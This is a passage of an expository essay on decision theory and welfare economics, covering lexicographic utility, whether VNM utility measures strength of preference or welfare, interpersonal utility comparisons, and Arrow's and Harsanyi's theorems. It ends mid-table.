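Melvin Hausner's theory can accommodate such preferences. It gives each outcome a list of utilities, with as many levels as the agent needs. The agent compares gambles by their expected utility at the first level, breaks ties at the second, and so on, as a dictionary orders words by their first letters and then by their second. Such an order is called lexicographic. Hausner proved that an agent has a representation of this form if her preferences satisfy the other three axioms. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered the idea.

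Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, take an example about money from the economist John Chipman. At the first level, bankruptcy has utility 0 and every positive amount of wealth has utility 1. At the second level, bankruptcy has utility −1 and the positive amounts have utilities 2, 3, 4 and so on.

| Gamble | First level | Second level |
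|---|---|---|
| Wealth 2 for sure | 1 | 2 |
| 99% wealth 10, 1% bankruptcy | 0.99 | 9.89 |
| 99% wealth 5, 1% bankruptcy | 0.99 | 4.94 |

The agent chooses a certain wealth of 2 over either gamble, whatever the gambles' second-level values. Between the two gambles, which carry the same risk of bankruptcy, she chooses the one with more expected wealth. Chipman used a similar pair of levels, the first being the chance of reaching some target wealth, to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

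Some ratios are still available to her. Relative to wealth 2, wealth 5 is three times as good as wealth 3, since all three have the same first-level utility and the second-level steps are 3 and 1. Relative to bankruptcy, the first-level ratio of any two wealth levels is 1. The second level cannot improve on this, because of the freedom that Hausner's theorem leaves in choosing the numbers. With two levels, as Shakerinava and colleagues state the result, the functions that represent the same preferences are

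u₁′ = a·u₁ + b and u₂′ = c·u₂ + d·u₁ + e,

where a and c are positive and b, d and e can be any numbers. The first-level function behaves just like a VNM utility function. But we may add any multiple of it to the second. Adding 100·u₁ leaves bankruptcy at −1 and turns the wealth levels into 102, 103, 104 and so on. The second-level step from bankruptcy to wealth 2 has grown from 3 to 103 with no change in any choice. So the −1 in Chipman's example is idle, and second-level ratios mean something only among outcomes that tie at the first level.

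According to Blume and colleagues, an agent needs at most n − 1 levels when there are n outcomes, but may need infinitely many when there are infinitely many outcomes, unless one adds a further axiom. In Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971), the levels come from sorting the agent's preference intervals, the steps from one gamble to a better one, into classes. In effect, two steps belong to the same class when one is some finite multiple of the other, and each class needs its own unit.

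It is hard to show that anyone values survival infinitely more than ordinary goods. If someone refuses to swap ice cream for cake when the swap carries a one in a million chance of death, it follows only that the utility difference between death and ice cream is more than 999,999 times the difference between ice cream and cake. Refusals at smaller probabilities would raise this lower bound, but it would remain finite. People who cross a street for a $10 bill are evidence against such preferences, since an agent who had them would cross only if staying put were at least as dangerous.

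People's stated principles can reveal things about their utilities that their choices can't. *VNM expected utility theory*, by the LessWrong contributor Academian, discusses a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, that he would prefer an 80% chance of living forever, plus a 0.0001% chance of an immensely long life, to an 80.0001% chance of living any finite number of years. Academian suggests that Yudkowsky may rank immortality on a level above all finite lifespans. The preference alone doesn't require this. If death has utility 0 and the utilities of finite lives never exceed some ceiling, an ordinary VNM function that puts immortality slightly above the ceiling would produce the same choice. But Yudkowsky also says that he loves life without any upper bound. If that means that the utilities of finite lives grow without limit, no finite utility for immortality could exceed them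 all, and the obvious way to rank immortality higher is to add a second level.

Academian proposes keeping all four axioms and reinterpreting the word "preference" relative to a context, meaning the set of outcomes at stake. A preference is strong in a context if it stands in some non-zero ratio to the strongest preferences there, and the VNM axioms apply only to strong preferences. VNM indifference then means that the agent doesn't care enough to give up any chance of the important things. For example, in a context that contains only socks and ice cream, an agent's preference for green socks over red can have a non-zero ratio to her other preferences. If we add immortality and human extinction, the two pairs of socks may get the same utility, although she would still choose the green pair if nothing else were at stake.

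This uses the first level of a Hausner representation and leaves the rest to break ties. Academian thinks that little is lost, since exact ties at the first level are rare. An agent who isn't sure whether two options tie should keep thinking about the important outcomes. The essay's most plausible exception is a bidder in two sock auctions that end at the same moment, who runs out of time to work out which colour is better for her chances of immortality. But if ties are that rare, a preference about socks almost never affects what an agent does, which seems wrong for ordinary people. A finite but tiny ratio fits them better, and the context sets aside differences too small to be worth measuring.

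The essay also applies the idea to fairness. A parent is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. The independence axiom implies that she should be indifferent between the toss and either choice. Academian reads this as requiring only that she wouldn't give up anything important for the toss. If the context contains nothing but cars, she must refuse a version of the toss with a 2% chance that neither child gets one. She may still prefer the fair toss when she gives up nothing for it. This reinterpretation removes the conflict with the VNM axioms, but her preference for the toss still has no utility at any level, because Hausner's theorem also assumes independence. The essay's alternative is to treat "her son gets the car after a fair toss" as a different outcome from "her son gets the car". Academian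 admits that this makes the theorem harder to apply, because it assumes that the agent doesn't care where the probabilities come from.

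## Whether utility from gambles measures how strongly someone prefers

Suppose a person prefers C to B and B to A, and judges going from A to B to be as big an improvement as going from B to C. She is also indifferent between B for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of A. If A is 0 and C is 1, her VNM utility for B is 0.7, but B is 0.5 on a scale based on her judgements of improvement.

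Measured by the gambles, the step from A to B is 7/3 times the step from B to C, but she judges the two steps to be equal. In this section, strength of preference means direct judgements of difference like hers, and the question is whether gambles measure it. Much of the dispute took place in welfare economics, so the section also covers the stakes for a person's welfare.

### Building a scale from judged differences

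The 0.7 comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and the 0.5 also comes from a theorem. Franz Alt proved a version of the second theorem in 1936, Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet proved another in 1955, and David Krantz and colleagues gave the standard treatment in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). They all start from a difference ordering, which ranks steps from one outcome to another instead of the outcomes themselves.

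1. The person can compare any two steps, and her comparisons are transitive.
2. Reversing two steps reverses their order. If A to B is at least as great an improvement as C to D, then D to C is at least as great an improvement as B to A.
3. Larger steps add up to larger steps. If A to B is at least as large as A′ to B′, and B to C at least as large as B′ to C′, then A to C is at least as large as A′ to C′.
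4. There are enough outcomes to mark off a copy of any smaller step inside a larger one.
5. Enough copies of any improvement, laid end to end, will exceed any other. This does the work that continuity does for gambles.

If she meets these conditions, there is a value function v such that the step from A to B is at least as large as the step from C to D exactly when v(B) − v(A) ≥ v(D) − v(C).

To find v, we can set v(A) = 0 and v(C) = 1, which makes v(B) = 0.5. The outcome she judges midway between A and B gets 0.25, and the one midway between B and C gets 0.75. If the step from C to a better outcome D equals the step from A to C, then v(D) = 2. Any other function that fits her judgements must also give equal differences to equal steps, so its values at A and C determine all the rest. Like VNM utility, v is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation.

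The fourth condition matters more than it seems, because if A, B and C were the only outcomes and she judged the step from A to B to be larger than the step from B to C, v(B) could be anything between 0.5 and 1.

Economists have mostly distrusted v because it doesn't come from choices. Choices between sure outcomes reveal some comparisons of steps. For example, if she prefers C to B, the step from A to C must be larger than the step from A to B. But these choices can't reveal whether the step from A to B is larger than the step from B to C, so someone has to ask her.

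### Value and the attitude to risk

Both u and v rank sure outcomes in her order of preference, so we can write

u = f(v)

for some increasing function f. Here f(0) = 0, f(0.5) = 0.7 and f(1) = 1. The gamble has an expected v of 0.7, and yet she finds it no better than an outcome whose v is 0.5. She is averse to risk in v, which makes f concave if she is like this throughout. If f were a straight line, she would be neutral to risk in v, and u and v would be the same scale.

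Textbooks usually define risk aversion in terms of money, but a person can dislike risks to her money without disliking risks in v. Suppose her VNM utility for wealth x is √x. At least four combinations of v and f would produce this function.

| v(x) | f(v) | What an extra dollar is worth to her as she gets richer | Attitude to risk in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | √v | the same | averse |
| √x | v | less | neutral |
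| log x | e^(v/2) | much less | seeking |
| x² | v^(1/4) | more | strongly averse |

Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, uses a similar set of cases to show why welfare seems unobservable. All four people would choose alike in every gamble over money. The usual measure of risk attitude, u″/u′, has two parts:

u″/u′ = v″/v′ + v′ · f″/f′.

The first part is the rate at which marginal value changes. The second is her attitude to risk in v, weighted by how much v varies with money. With v = log x, the two parts are −1/x and 1/(2x), which add up to −1/(2x), the same total as for the person who is neutral to risk in v.

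Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, reject the common view that expected utility theory ties risk aversion to the diminishing marginal utility of money. They treat marginal utility and the attitude to "pure risk" as separate inputs into risk attitude.

### Early warnings

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM) warned against hastily reading utility differences as strengths of preference. In 1954, Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that economists were using "utility" for two quantities. Earlier economists had meant an amount of satisfaction that a person could report by introspection, while VNM utility is derived from choices between gambles. Both are cardinal, but the theory doesn't imply that one is a linear function of the other. William Baumol's 1958 paper *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* made the related point that VNM numbers are meant to predict how someone ranks gambles and represent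 only that ranking.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed this mistake among common fallacies in *Games and Decisions* (1957). If u(A) − u(B) is greater than u(C) − u(D), they wrote, it doesn't follow that the person prefers the change from B to A to the change from D to C. She has only chosen between gambles and has never been asked to compare changes. The inference would fail for the person who puts B midway, since her utility differences are 0.7 and 0.3 even though she regards the two changes as equal.

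These warnings are right about what the theorem proves, but they leave open whether someone could add the missing link as a separate claim, for example that a reasonable person is always neutral to risk in v. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should maximise their expected benefit rather than expected wealth. The philosopher John Broome gave the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" to the claim that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives her more expected welfare. If this is true, VNM utility derived from which prospects are better for a person measures her welfare.

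### Harsanyi against Sen and Weymark

John Harsanyi needed such a link to argue for utilitarianism, the view that overall good is the sum of everyone's welfare. In the 1950s, he proved that under certain conditions overall good is a sum of individuals' VNM utilities, and he took this to establish utilitarianism. Amartya Sen accepted the theorem but not the interpretation. He wrote that VNM utilities are important for predicting choices under uncertainty, but that "there is no obligation" to use them whenever one talks about welfare. Mongin and Pivato stress in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that Sen's point is not an ethical objection to utilitarianism, and even a convinced utilitarian could make it.

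John Weymark later made this point more precise. Any increasing transform of a utility function represents the same ordering, as long as we adjust the rule for evaluating gambles. If w = u², the person in our example has w(A) = 0, w(B) = 0.49 and w(C) = 1. We evaluate a gamble with w by averaging the square roots of its values and squaring the result. A 70% chance of C gets (0.7 · 1)² = 0.49, the same as B, and the ranking of all other gambles is also unchanged. Taking an expectation is simpler, but that simplicity is not evidence about welfare. In this case, w(B) happens to be very close to where she herself places B between A and C.

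Harsanyi replied that Sen's proposal was a "camouflage operation". If society should choose policies by adding up VNM utilities, he saw nothing to gain by refusing to call those utilities welfare. This would be a fair reply if only the choice of policy mattered, but its justification matters too. Adding up VNM utilities gives the step from A to B more than twice the weight of the step from B to C. If the two steps are equal in welfare, the sum gives extra weight to gains that start from a lower level, which is prioritarianism, a rival to utilitarianism. Dietrich argues that Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism whenever people are averse to risk in welfare.

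One way to secure the link is to add an axiom. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, discuss an earlier proposal that connects gambles with judged differences. A coin toss between x and y is at least as good as one between z and w if and only if

v(x) − v(z) ≥ v(w) − v(y).

The person judges the steps from A to B and from B to C to be equal, so under this axiom she would be indifferent between B for sure and a coin toss between A and C. But she requires a 70% chance of C, so she violates the axiom. Fleurbaey and Mongin find the proposal question-begging, since the axiom assumes almost exactly what Harsanyi's critics deny.

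Fleurbaey and Mongin offer an indirect argument. They consider an old-style utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare and has never thought about risk. She then extends her ranking to gambles, obeying the VNM axioms and following everyone's preferences when they agree. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, under some technical conditions, each person's VNM utility must then be a linear function of their welfare.

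For example, suppose each of two people has VNM utility equal to the square root of welfare. The utilitarian is indifferent between giving each of them 1 unit of welfare and giving one of them 2 and the other 0. But by Harsanyi's theorem, she must rank gambles by a weighted sum of the two people's VNM utilities. With equal weights, the totals are 2 for the equal division and about 1.41 for the unequal one, so she cannot be indifferent. Unequal weights don't help, because she is also indifferent when the other person gets the 2 units, and this requires the weights to be equal.

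This argument answers Sen if we accept everything it assumes about the utilitarian. But someone who trusts the judgement that B is midway can instead reject one of those assumptions. If people's utilities are a nonlinear function of their welfare, the theorem implies that a utilitarian about sure outcomes must give up either the VNM axioms or the principle of following unanimous preferences between gambles. Some people may be willing to give up one of these to keep utility separate from welfare.

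### Did welfare have a scale to begin with?

Broome begins his defence of Bernoulli's hypothesis by doubting that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another, which utilitarians need to know. If we don't, we can define these amounts by how we weigh gains and losses under risk. Weymark (2005) responds to two such proposals in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He credits Broome and Mathias Risse with noticing a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but denies that it gives a compelling reason to treat utility as cardinal. He finds that another of Broome's proposals uses a strength-of-preference relation in addition to the VNM axioms. This would bring back the direct comparisons of differences that VNM utility was supposed to make unnecessary.

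Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), takes the doubt further. She notices that Harsanyi and Sen seem unable to understand each other. Harsanyi writes as if a concept needs a measurement procedure to mean anything, while Sen is content to say that his welfare numbers reflect his own views of the "levels and gaps". Greaves rejects both standards. Physicists can't define mass by a measurement procedure that doesn't also involve force or an inertial frame, but "mass" is still a perfectly good term. And someone who makes up the word "blorg" and wonders whether the Prime Minister's house is blorg doesn't give the question any content by claiming to know the answer by introspection.

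Her own proposal is that "well-being" was partly indeterminate before decision theory. She compares it to "twice as big", said of cubic packages. Everyone agrees which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, people may have agreed about which lives were better without having settled what would make one improvement twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to make the term more precise by stipulating that differences in well-being are differences in VNM utility, just as a physicist can stipulate that "mass" means rest mass. The complaint that he never proved the two equal would then have no definite content.

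Greaves also looks for rival scales that don't depend on VNM utility, and finds three suggestions.

- If well-being is happiness, we could count the distinguishable states of happiness between two levels.
- We could use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as a rate of neural firing.
- If the goodness of a life were a sum of separate contributions from health, housing, education and so on, that additive form would itself fix a scale.

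She thinks that the first two may have little to do with how much a change matters, and that the separability required by the third isn't plausible in this example. VNM utility at least comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" either referred to a scale that agrees with VNM utility or was indeterminate between that scale and others.

Judged differences are missing from this list, and they seem to me the most serious rival. By Greaves's own rule, a stipulation may settle open cases but may not make false what was already true. If it is already true that B is midway between A and C for some person, then putting B at 0.7 changes the meaning of the word instead of making it more precise. Her defence of Harsanyi therefore works only if such judgements are also indeterminate, which is believable for a comparison between a good marriage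 and a good career, but less so for modest sums of money, where people can give fairly definite answers. Even if Greaves is right about what "well-being" meant, a person's judgements of difference and her choices between gambles can still yield two scales, and how often they agree is an empirical question.

### Deriving a second scale from the same choices

Sen and Weymark never said how to measure welfare if not by VNM utility. Dietrich tries to do so without asking anyone to judge differences. He uses the same ranking of gambles that gives VNM utility, but adds three hypotheses about a welfare function W. The first weakens Bernoulli's neutrality to risk in welfare, and the other two are additional assumptions. He also allows W to represent strength of preference instead of welfare, as v does.

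Under the first hypothesis, Constant Intrinsic Risk Attitude, if we raise every possible welfare level in a gamble by the same amount, the sure welfare that is as good as the gamble rises by that amount too. For example, if an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for sure, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as 2.4. The same condition would be implausible for money. A person might accept $2,000 in place of an even chance of owning nothing or $10,000, but would hardly accept $102,000 in place of an even chance of $100,000 or $110,000. According to Dietrich, this is because $10,000 makes much less difference to the welfare of someone who is already rich, so the second gamble involves less risk in welfare.

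Under this hypothesis, and assuming smooth functions,

u = (e^(ρW) − 1)/ρ, or equivalently W = log(ρu + 1)/ρ,

where ρ is negative for someone averse to risk in welfare and positive for someone who seeks it. When ρ = 0, the formula becomes W = u.

The second hypothesis, Full-range, fixes ρ. It requires that for every real number there is some situation, realistic or not, that gives the person that much welfare. If ρ is negative, her utility u approaches a ceiling of −1/ρ as W grows without limit, so the ceiling determines ρ. The third hypothesis, Normalisation, sets W to 0 and its slope to 1 at a reference point such as the poverty line. The difference ratios don't depend on Normalisation, because W is unique up to a positive affine transformation without it.

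We can apply this to the person whose utility for B is 0.7. Her choices among A, B and C are the same in every row below. The rows differ only in the limits of her utilities for other outcomes, which may be imaginary.

| Limits of u, with A at 0 and C at 1 | B's position between A and C on Dietrich's scale |
|---|---|
| Ceiling at 1.05, no floor | 0.36 |
| Ceiling at 1.225, no floor | 0.50 |
| Ceiling at 2, no floor | 0.62 |
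| No ceiling, no floor | 0.70 |
| Floor at −1, no ceiling | 0.77 |

The method recovers her judgement only if the ceiling is at 1.225. To find the ceiling, we would have to know how she would gamble on outcomes better than any she has encountered. If her utilities have both a ceiling and a floor, no W satisfies the first two hypotheses, and Dietrich's theorem excludes this case. The case is plausible, since the best and worst possible lives may well be only finitely good and bad.

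Dietrich's own example with money has the same weakness. Suppose wealth can be any positive amount and a person's relative risk aversion is constant. His method then gives her a logarithmic W, however averse to risk she is. He counts this as an advantage, because economists disagree about how risk-averse people are. But she gets a logarithmic W even if she values every gamble at its expected payout, because her wealth has a lower limit and her welfare, by hypothesis, has none. If we allow unlimited debt and she still values gambles at their expected payouts, W becomes linear. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 is as great an improvement as going from $20,000 to $40,000 if W is logarithmic, but only half as great if W is linear. It is hard to believe that this comparison depends on whether she could in principle owe an unlimited amount.

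We can't refute the three hypotheses from her choices alone, because Dietrich proves that exactly one W satisfies them for any smooth ranking of gambles whose utilities are unbounded in at least one direction. But we could test them against her judgements of difference. Let P be the outcome she judges midway between A and B, and Q the one midway between B and C. If her attitude to risk in v is constant, and B is as good as a 70% chance of C with A otherwise, then P should be as good as a 60% chance of B with A otherwise, and Q as good as a 60% chance of C with B otherwise. If she required 60% in the first case and only 52% in the second, v could not be the W of the first hypothesis.

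Dietrich defends constancy by arguing that people's attitudes to gaining or losing welfare are stable character traits. Some people are cautious and others reckless, whatever their situation. He admits that other hypotheses are possible. For instance, if we required the attitude to be constant for proportional changes in welfare, the same choices would yield an exponential transform of W, with different ratios between differences. He prefers his own version because a good scale should let us compare differences, and a stable character would treat equal differences alike. This is reasonable, but it assumes that some differences in welfare really are equal, and someone who shares Greaves's doubts would ask what makes them equal.

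### Measuring both scales in the same people

Psychologists and decision analysts have measured u and v in the same people since at least the early 1980s, when Roman Krzysztofowicz compared the two functions. In one of the larger field studies, *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* (1997), Ale Smidts interviewed roughly 250 Dutch farmers about the prices of their potatoes, a risk they faced every year. He measured their utilities with lotteries and their strength of preference with questions that involved no risk, and concluded that the two were distinct.

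But a difference between the measured scales need not come from f. To calculate that B has a utility of 0.7, we assumed that a 70% chance counts for 0.7 in the person's decision. In rank-dependent theories of choice, which include modern prospect theory, a person gives the better prize of a gamble a decision weight w(p) that may differ from its probability p. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that for gains the typical weight is

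w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

This gives w(0.7) ≈ 0.53. A person with typical weights who is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of C therefore has a utility of about 0.53 for B. Her judgement was 0.5, so most of the gap disappears without any bend in f. Similarly, w(0.5) ≈ 0.42, so someone whose u and v were identical would be indifferent between an even gamble and an outcome only 42% of the way up. A researcher who assumed expected utility would assign that outcome a utility of 0.5 and conclude that she was averse to risk in v.

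Mohammed Abdellaoui, Carolina Barrios and Peter Wakker tested this explanation in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (2007), with about fifty students in France. The students judged differences between sums of money directly. They also stated the sure sums that were as good to them as gambles with a 1/3 or a 2/3 chance of the better prize. In a third kind of task, the trade-off method, the researchers started with a sum x₀ and two fixed sums, g and a larger one G. They looked for the x₁ that made a student indifferent between

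- x₁ with probability p, otherwise g, and
- x₀ with probability p, otherwise G.

They then put x₁ in place of x₀ and looked for the x₂ that restored indifference. So long as the prizes keep their order, the two indifferences require

w(p) · (u(x₁) − u(x₀)) = (1 − w(p)) · (u(G) − u(g)) = w(p) · (u(x₂) − u(x₁)).

The steps from x₀ to x₁ and from x₁ to x₂ are therefore equal in utility, whatever weight the student gives to p. Under expected utility theory, where w(p) = p, the different gambles gave conflicting utilities. When the researchers corrected for probability weighting, the conflict disappeared and the utilities agreed well with the students' direct judgements.

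This is the best evidence that choices under risk and judgements of difference can draw on a single scale. The trade-off method makes it stronger because nobody had to choose weights to produce the agreement. If we estimated the weights by assuming u = v, agreement would prove nothing, because we could always produce it by choosing suitable weights, such as w(0.7) = 0.5 for our person.

Agreement between u and v would be weak evidence if both functions were nearly straight over the sums in the experiment, since any two straight lines agree after a change of zero and unit. People could also produce agreement by using the same habit for both kinds of question, such as always splitting the difference in dollars. To rule out these explanations, an experiment needs sums large enough to produce clear curvature, and it has to compare u and v for each person, because the averages can agree even when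 each person's two functions differ.

Agreement of this kind also gives Harsanyi less support than it might seem to. Someone with w(0.7) = 0.5 violates the independence axiom, so she has no VNM utility function. We get the scale that matches her judgements by removing the effect of her probability weights, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem requires people without such weights. Even a perfect match between u and v would not make either a measure of welfare, since people also care about things that hardly affect their own lives, such as the choice of a charity.

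## Why the utilities of two agents have no common unit

Ann prefers A to B, and Bob prefers B to A. On Ann's VNM utility scale, the gap between A and B is 2, a sandwich on an ordinary day adds 1, and a holiday adds 20. On Bob's scale, the same three differences are 3, 3 and 10. Someone who has to choose between A and B for both of them might want to know whose preference is stronger.

| | Ann's preference | Bob's preference | Ann's divided by Bob's |
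|---|---|---|---|
| On each person's own scale | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| In sandwiches | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| In holidays | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

In sandwiches, Ann's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. In holidays, Bob's is three times as strong as Ann's.

The figures on each person's own scale do not show whose preference is stronger, since multiplying all of Bob's utilities by 100 turns his gap of 3 into 300 without changing any of his choices. But the figures in sandwiches and holidays are ratios of utility differences, so rescaling either person's utilities does not change them. Bob's gap becomes 300, his sandwich 300 and his holiday 1,000, so the gap is still worth one sandwich or 0.3 of a holiday.

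The disagreement therefore comes from the reference points. Ann values a holiday at 20 sandwiches, and Bob values one at 3⅓. Measuring preference strength in holidays instead of sandwiches divides Ann's figure by 20 and Bob's by 3⅓, so the ratio of hers to his falls by a factor of 6, from 2 to 1/3. If they had valued a holiday at the same number of sandwiches, the two units would have given the same comparison. Even then, a sandwich might have mattered far more to one of them than to the other.

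Until the discussion turns to welfare, strength of preference will continue to mean the trade-offs each person accepts in gambles.

### Robbins and the missing "outside thing"

William Stanley Jevons wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* in the 1870s that, for all we know, one mind could be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another. Nobody could ever discover the difference, he argued, if the ratio were the same in every direction. The ratio has to be the same because if Ann were more sensitive only to food, her choices between food and holidays would reveal it. Narens and Luce (1983) find principles like Jevons's behind most economists' denials that we can compare utilities. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, connect the end of such comparisons with the removal of psychology from economics.

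The best-known denial that two people's utilities have a common unit is in Lionel Robbins's *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Robbins attacked an argument for redistribution that he thought most English economists accepted. The argument was that people value an extra pound less the more income they have, so a rich man values a pound less than a poor man does, and moving pounds from rich to poor raises total utility, provided that production doesn't suffer. Robbins accepted diminishing marginal utility as a claim about how one person ranks his own alternatives, but that claim doesn't relate the rich man's valuations to the poor man's.

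If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask him or watch what he buys. These methods can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. If asked, A and B may each claim to get more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. When a customer buys a loaf for sixpence, the sale shows that he prefers the loaf and the baker prefers the sixpence, but not which of them gains more.

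Robbins knew that people compare satisfactions every day. He observed that Western democracies assume, for tax purposes, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, and he regarded this as a convention. If someone from another civilisation claimed that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste, "we could not refute him". Robbins was willing to assume equality for convenience, though he said it filled him with indignation to be told that his neighbour was as capable of satisfaction as he was.

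Robbins did not mean any of this to stop economists from discussing policy. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

Satisfaction could have a definite amount in each mind even if nobody can find out what it is, and Jevons's remark makes most sense on that assumption. The problem is worse for VNM utility because whoever drew up Ann's scale chose its unit, so her utility of 2 isn't the amount of some hidden quantity. Even someone who could read both minds perfectly couldn't determine whether her unit is larger than Bob's, because there is no fact about this until someone says what the unit is supposed to measure.

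Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, begin with a remark from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions*. To relate two people's units, both people would have to measure the same thing, and "we do not seem to have any 'outside thing'" of that kind. (Caradonna and Raines themselves define utilities as comparable when a common unit measures all of them.)

We can convert between two thermometers with unfamiliar scales because both respond to the same temperature. We put both in melting ice and then in boiling water, work out the conversion from the two pairs of readings, and check it in a third bath. We can't convert between Ann's and Bob's utilities this way, because the same good may not make the same difference to both of them. If we assume that a sandwich does, one of Ann's units equals three of Bob's. If we assume that a holiday does, one of her units equals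 half of one of his. To choose between these conversions, we would already need to know how much difference a sandwich or a holiday makes to each of them, which is what we wanted to find out.

Putting both people's utilities into a standard mathematical form doesn't create a common unit either. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) scales each voter's utilities so that their squares add up to 1. One voter gives three candidates 0, 0.71 and −0.71, and another gives them 0.57, 0.22 and −0.79. Replacing the first candidate with the second raises one voter's utility by 0.71 and lowers the other's by 0.35. The paper explicitly rules out concluding from these numbers that the gain outweighs the loss. The standard form is meant to measure how far apart two voters' preferences are, and we could triple all of one voter's numbers without changing her preferences.

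### What different group decisions need to know

In 1970, Amartya Sen assumed various kinds of comparison between people's utilities and worked out which rules for group decisions each kind allows, rather than asking whether such comparisons are possible. A rule takes everyone's utility function and ranks the options. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) states the main condition, which is that a rule must rank the options the same way for any two sets of utility functions that contain the same information. We specify this information by listing the changes to people's utilities that make no real difference.

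In the table, u is a person's utility function and b is always positive. A subscript i means that each person may have a different constant.

| Assumption | Changes that make no difference | Meaningful comparisons between people | A rule that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal utility without comparison | aᵢ + bᵢ·u | None | Always follow one particular person |
| Comparable units | aᵢ + b·u | Gains and losses | Add up the utilities |
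| Full comparability | a + b·u | Gains, losses and levels | Favour the worst-off person |
| Fully meaningful numbers | None | All | Add up the square roots |

Suppose policy x gives Ann a utility of 4 and Bob 6, while policy y gives Ann 5 and Bob 3. Policy x has the higher sum, 10 to 8. It also ranks higher under maximin, which compares policies only by the utility of the worst-off person, since the lowest utility is 4 under x and 3 under y. Adding 10 to Bob's utilities leaves x with the higher sum, 20 to 18, but Ann is now the worst off under both policies, so y ranks higher under maximin. Maximin therefore requires comparable utility levels, while ranking by sum does not. Ranking by sum does require a common unit, because multiplying Ann's original utilities by 10 gives y the higher sum, 53 to 46.

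Ranking policies by the sum of the square roots of agents' utilities requires a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. Zero might, for example, represent a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Suppose two agents have utilities of 0 and 9 under one policy and 4 and 4 under another. The square roots add up to 3 and 4, so the second policy ranks higher. If we add 100 to all four utilities, the totals become about 20.44 and 20.40, and the first policy ranks higher.

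If the units of people's utilities are comparable but the levels are not, an impartial person has little choice but to rank options by the sum of utilities. Suppose one option gives Ann a utility of 3 and Bob 7, and another gives them 5 each. Since we may shift each person's scale separately, we can subtract 3 from Ann's utilities and 5 from Bob's, which turns (3, 7) and (5, 5) into (0, 2) and (2, 0). These differ only in who gets the 2, so an impartial person must call them equally good, and the original options must be equally good too. By the same reasoning, any two options with equal sums are equally good. If we also assume that a gain for everyone is an improvement, the option with the larger sum is always better.

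But we shouldn't infer from someone's rule what she thinks about measurement. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi's observation that a person may believe we can compare levels of well-being while denying that those levels matter morally. A utilitarian can know that Bob is worse off than Ann and still add up their well-being. Nebel also objects to treating every doubling of the numbers as only a change of unit, since the doubling could equally represent a world in which everyone is twice as well off. He would define comparability by facts about well-being itself, before anyone assigns numbers.

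### Why cardinal utilities don't escape Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule based only on people's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

1. It gives a ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone is better off with x than with y, it ranks x above y.
3. Its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.
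4. No one person's ranking always prevails.

VNM utilities contain more information than rankings, but they don't help by themselves, even if we relax the third condition so that the ranking of x and y can depend on everyone's utilities for those two options.

Suppose that in one society Ann's utilities for x and y are 10 and 0, and Bob's are 0 and 1. In another, hers are 1 and 0, and his are 0 and 10. Dividing Ann's utilities by 10 and multiplying Bob's by 10 turns the first set of numbers into the second. If those changes make no difference, any rule that meets the relaxed condition must rank x and y the same way in both societies, even though it seems that x should win in the first and y in the second.

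We can choose a and b to turn any two utilities into any other two in the same order. The rule can then depend only on who prefers x and who prefers y, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

A ratio between one person's utility differences involves at least three outcomes. When we said that Ann's gap between A and B was worth two sandwiches, we brought in other outcomes, which the third condition forbids. Some rules drop this condition by scaling each person's utilities between her worst and best options, so their ranking of x and y can change when someone adds an option z. If we instead keep the condition and allow comparisons between people in a common unit, adding up utilities meets all four conditions.

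### Harsanyi's theorem and where the weights come from

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 seems to produce a sum of utilities without comparing anyone. It concerns a fixed group of people whose preferences between gambles satisfy the VNM axioms. A planner ranks the same gambles, also in accordance with the axioms, and everyone agrees on the probabilities. If everyone in the group is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. It follows that the planner's utility function has the form

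W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where uᵢ is person i's VNM utility and the weights wᵢ and c are constants. If the planner also prefers any change that somebody wants and nobody opposes, we can choose weights that are all positive.

For example, take a gift to Ann, a gift to Bob and a picnic.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Planner |
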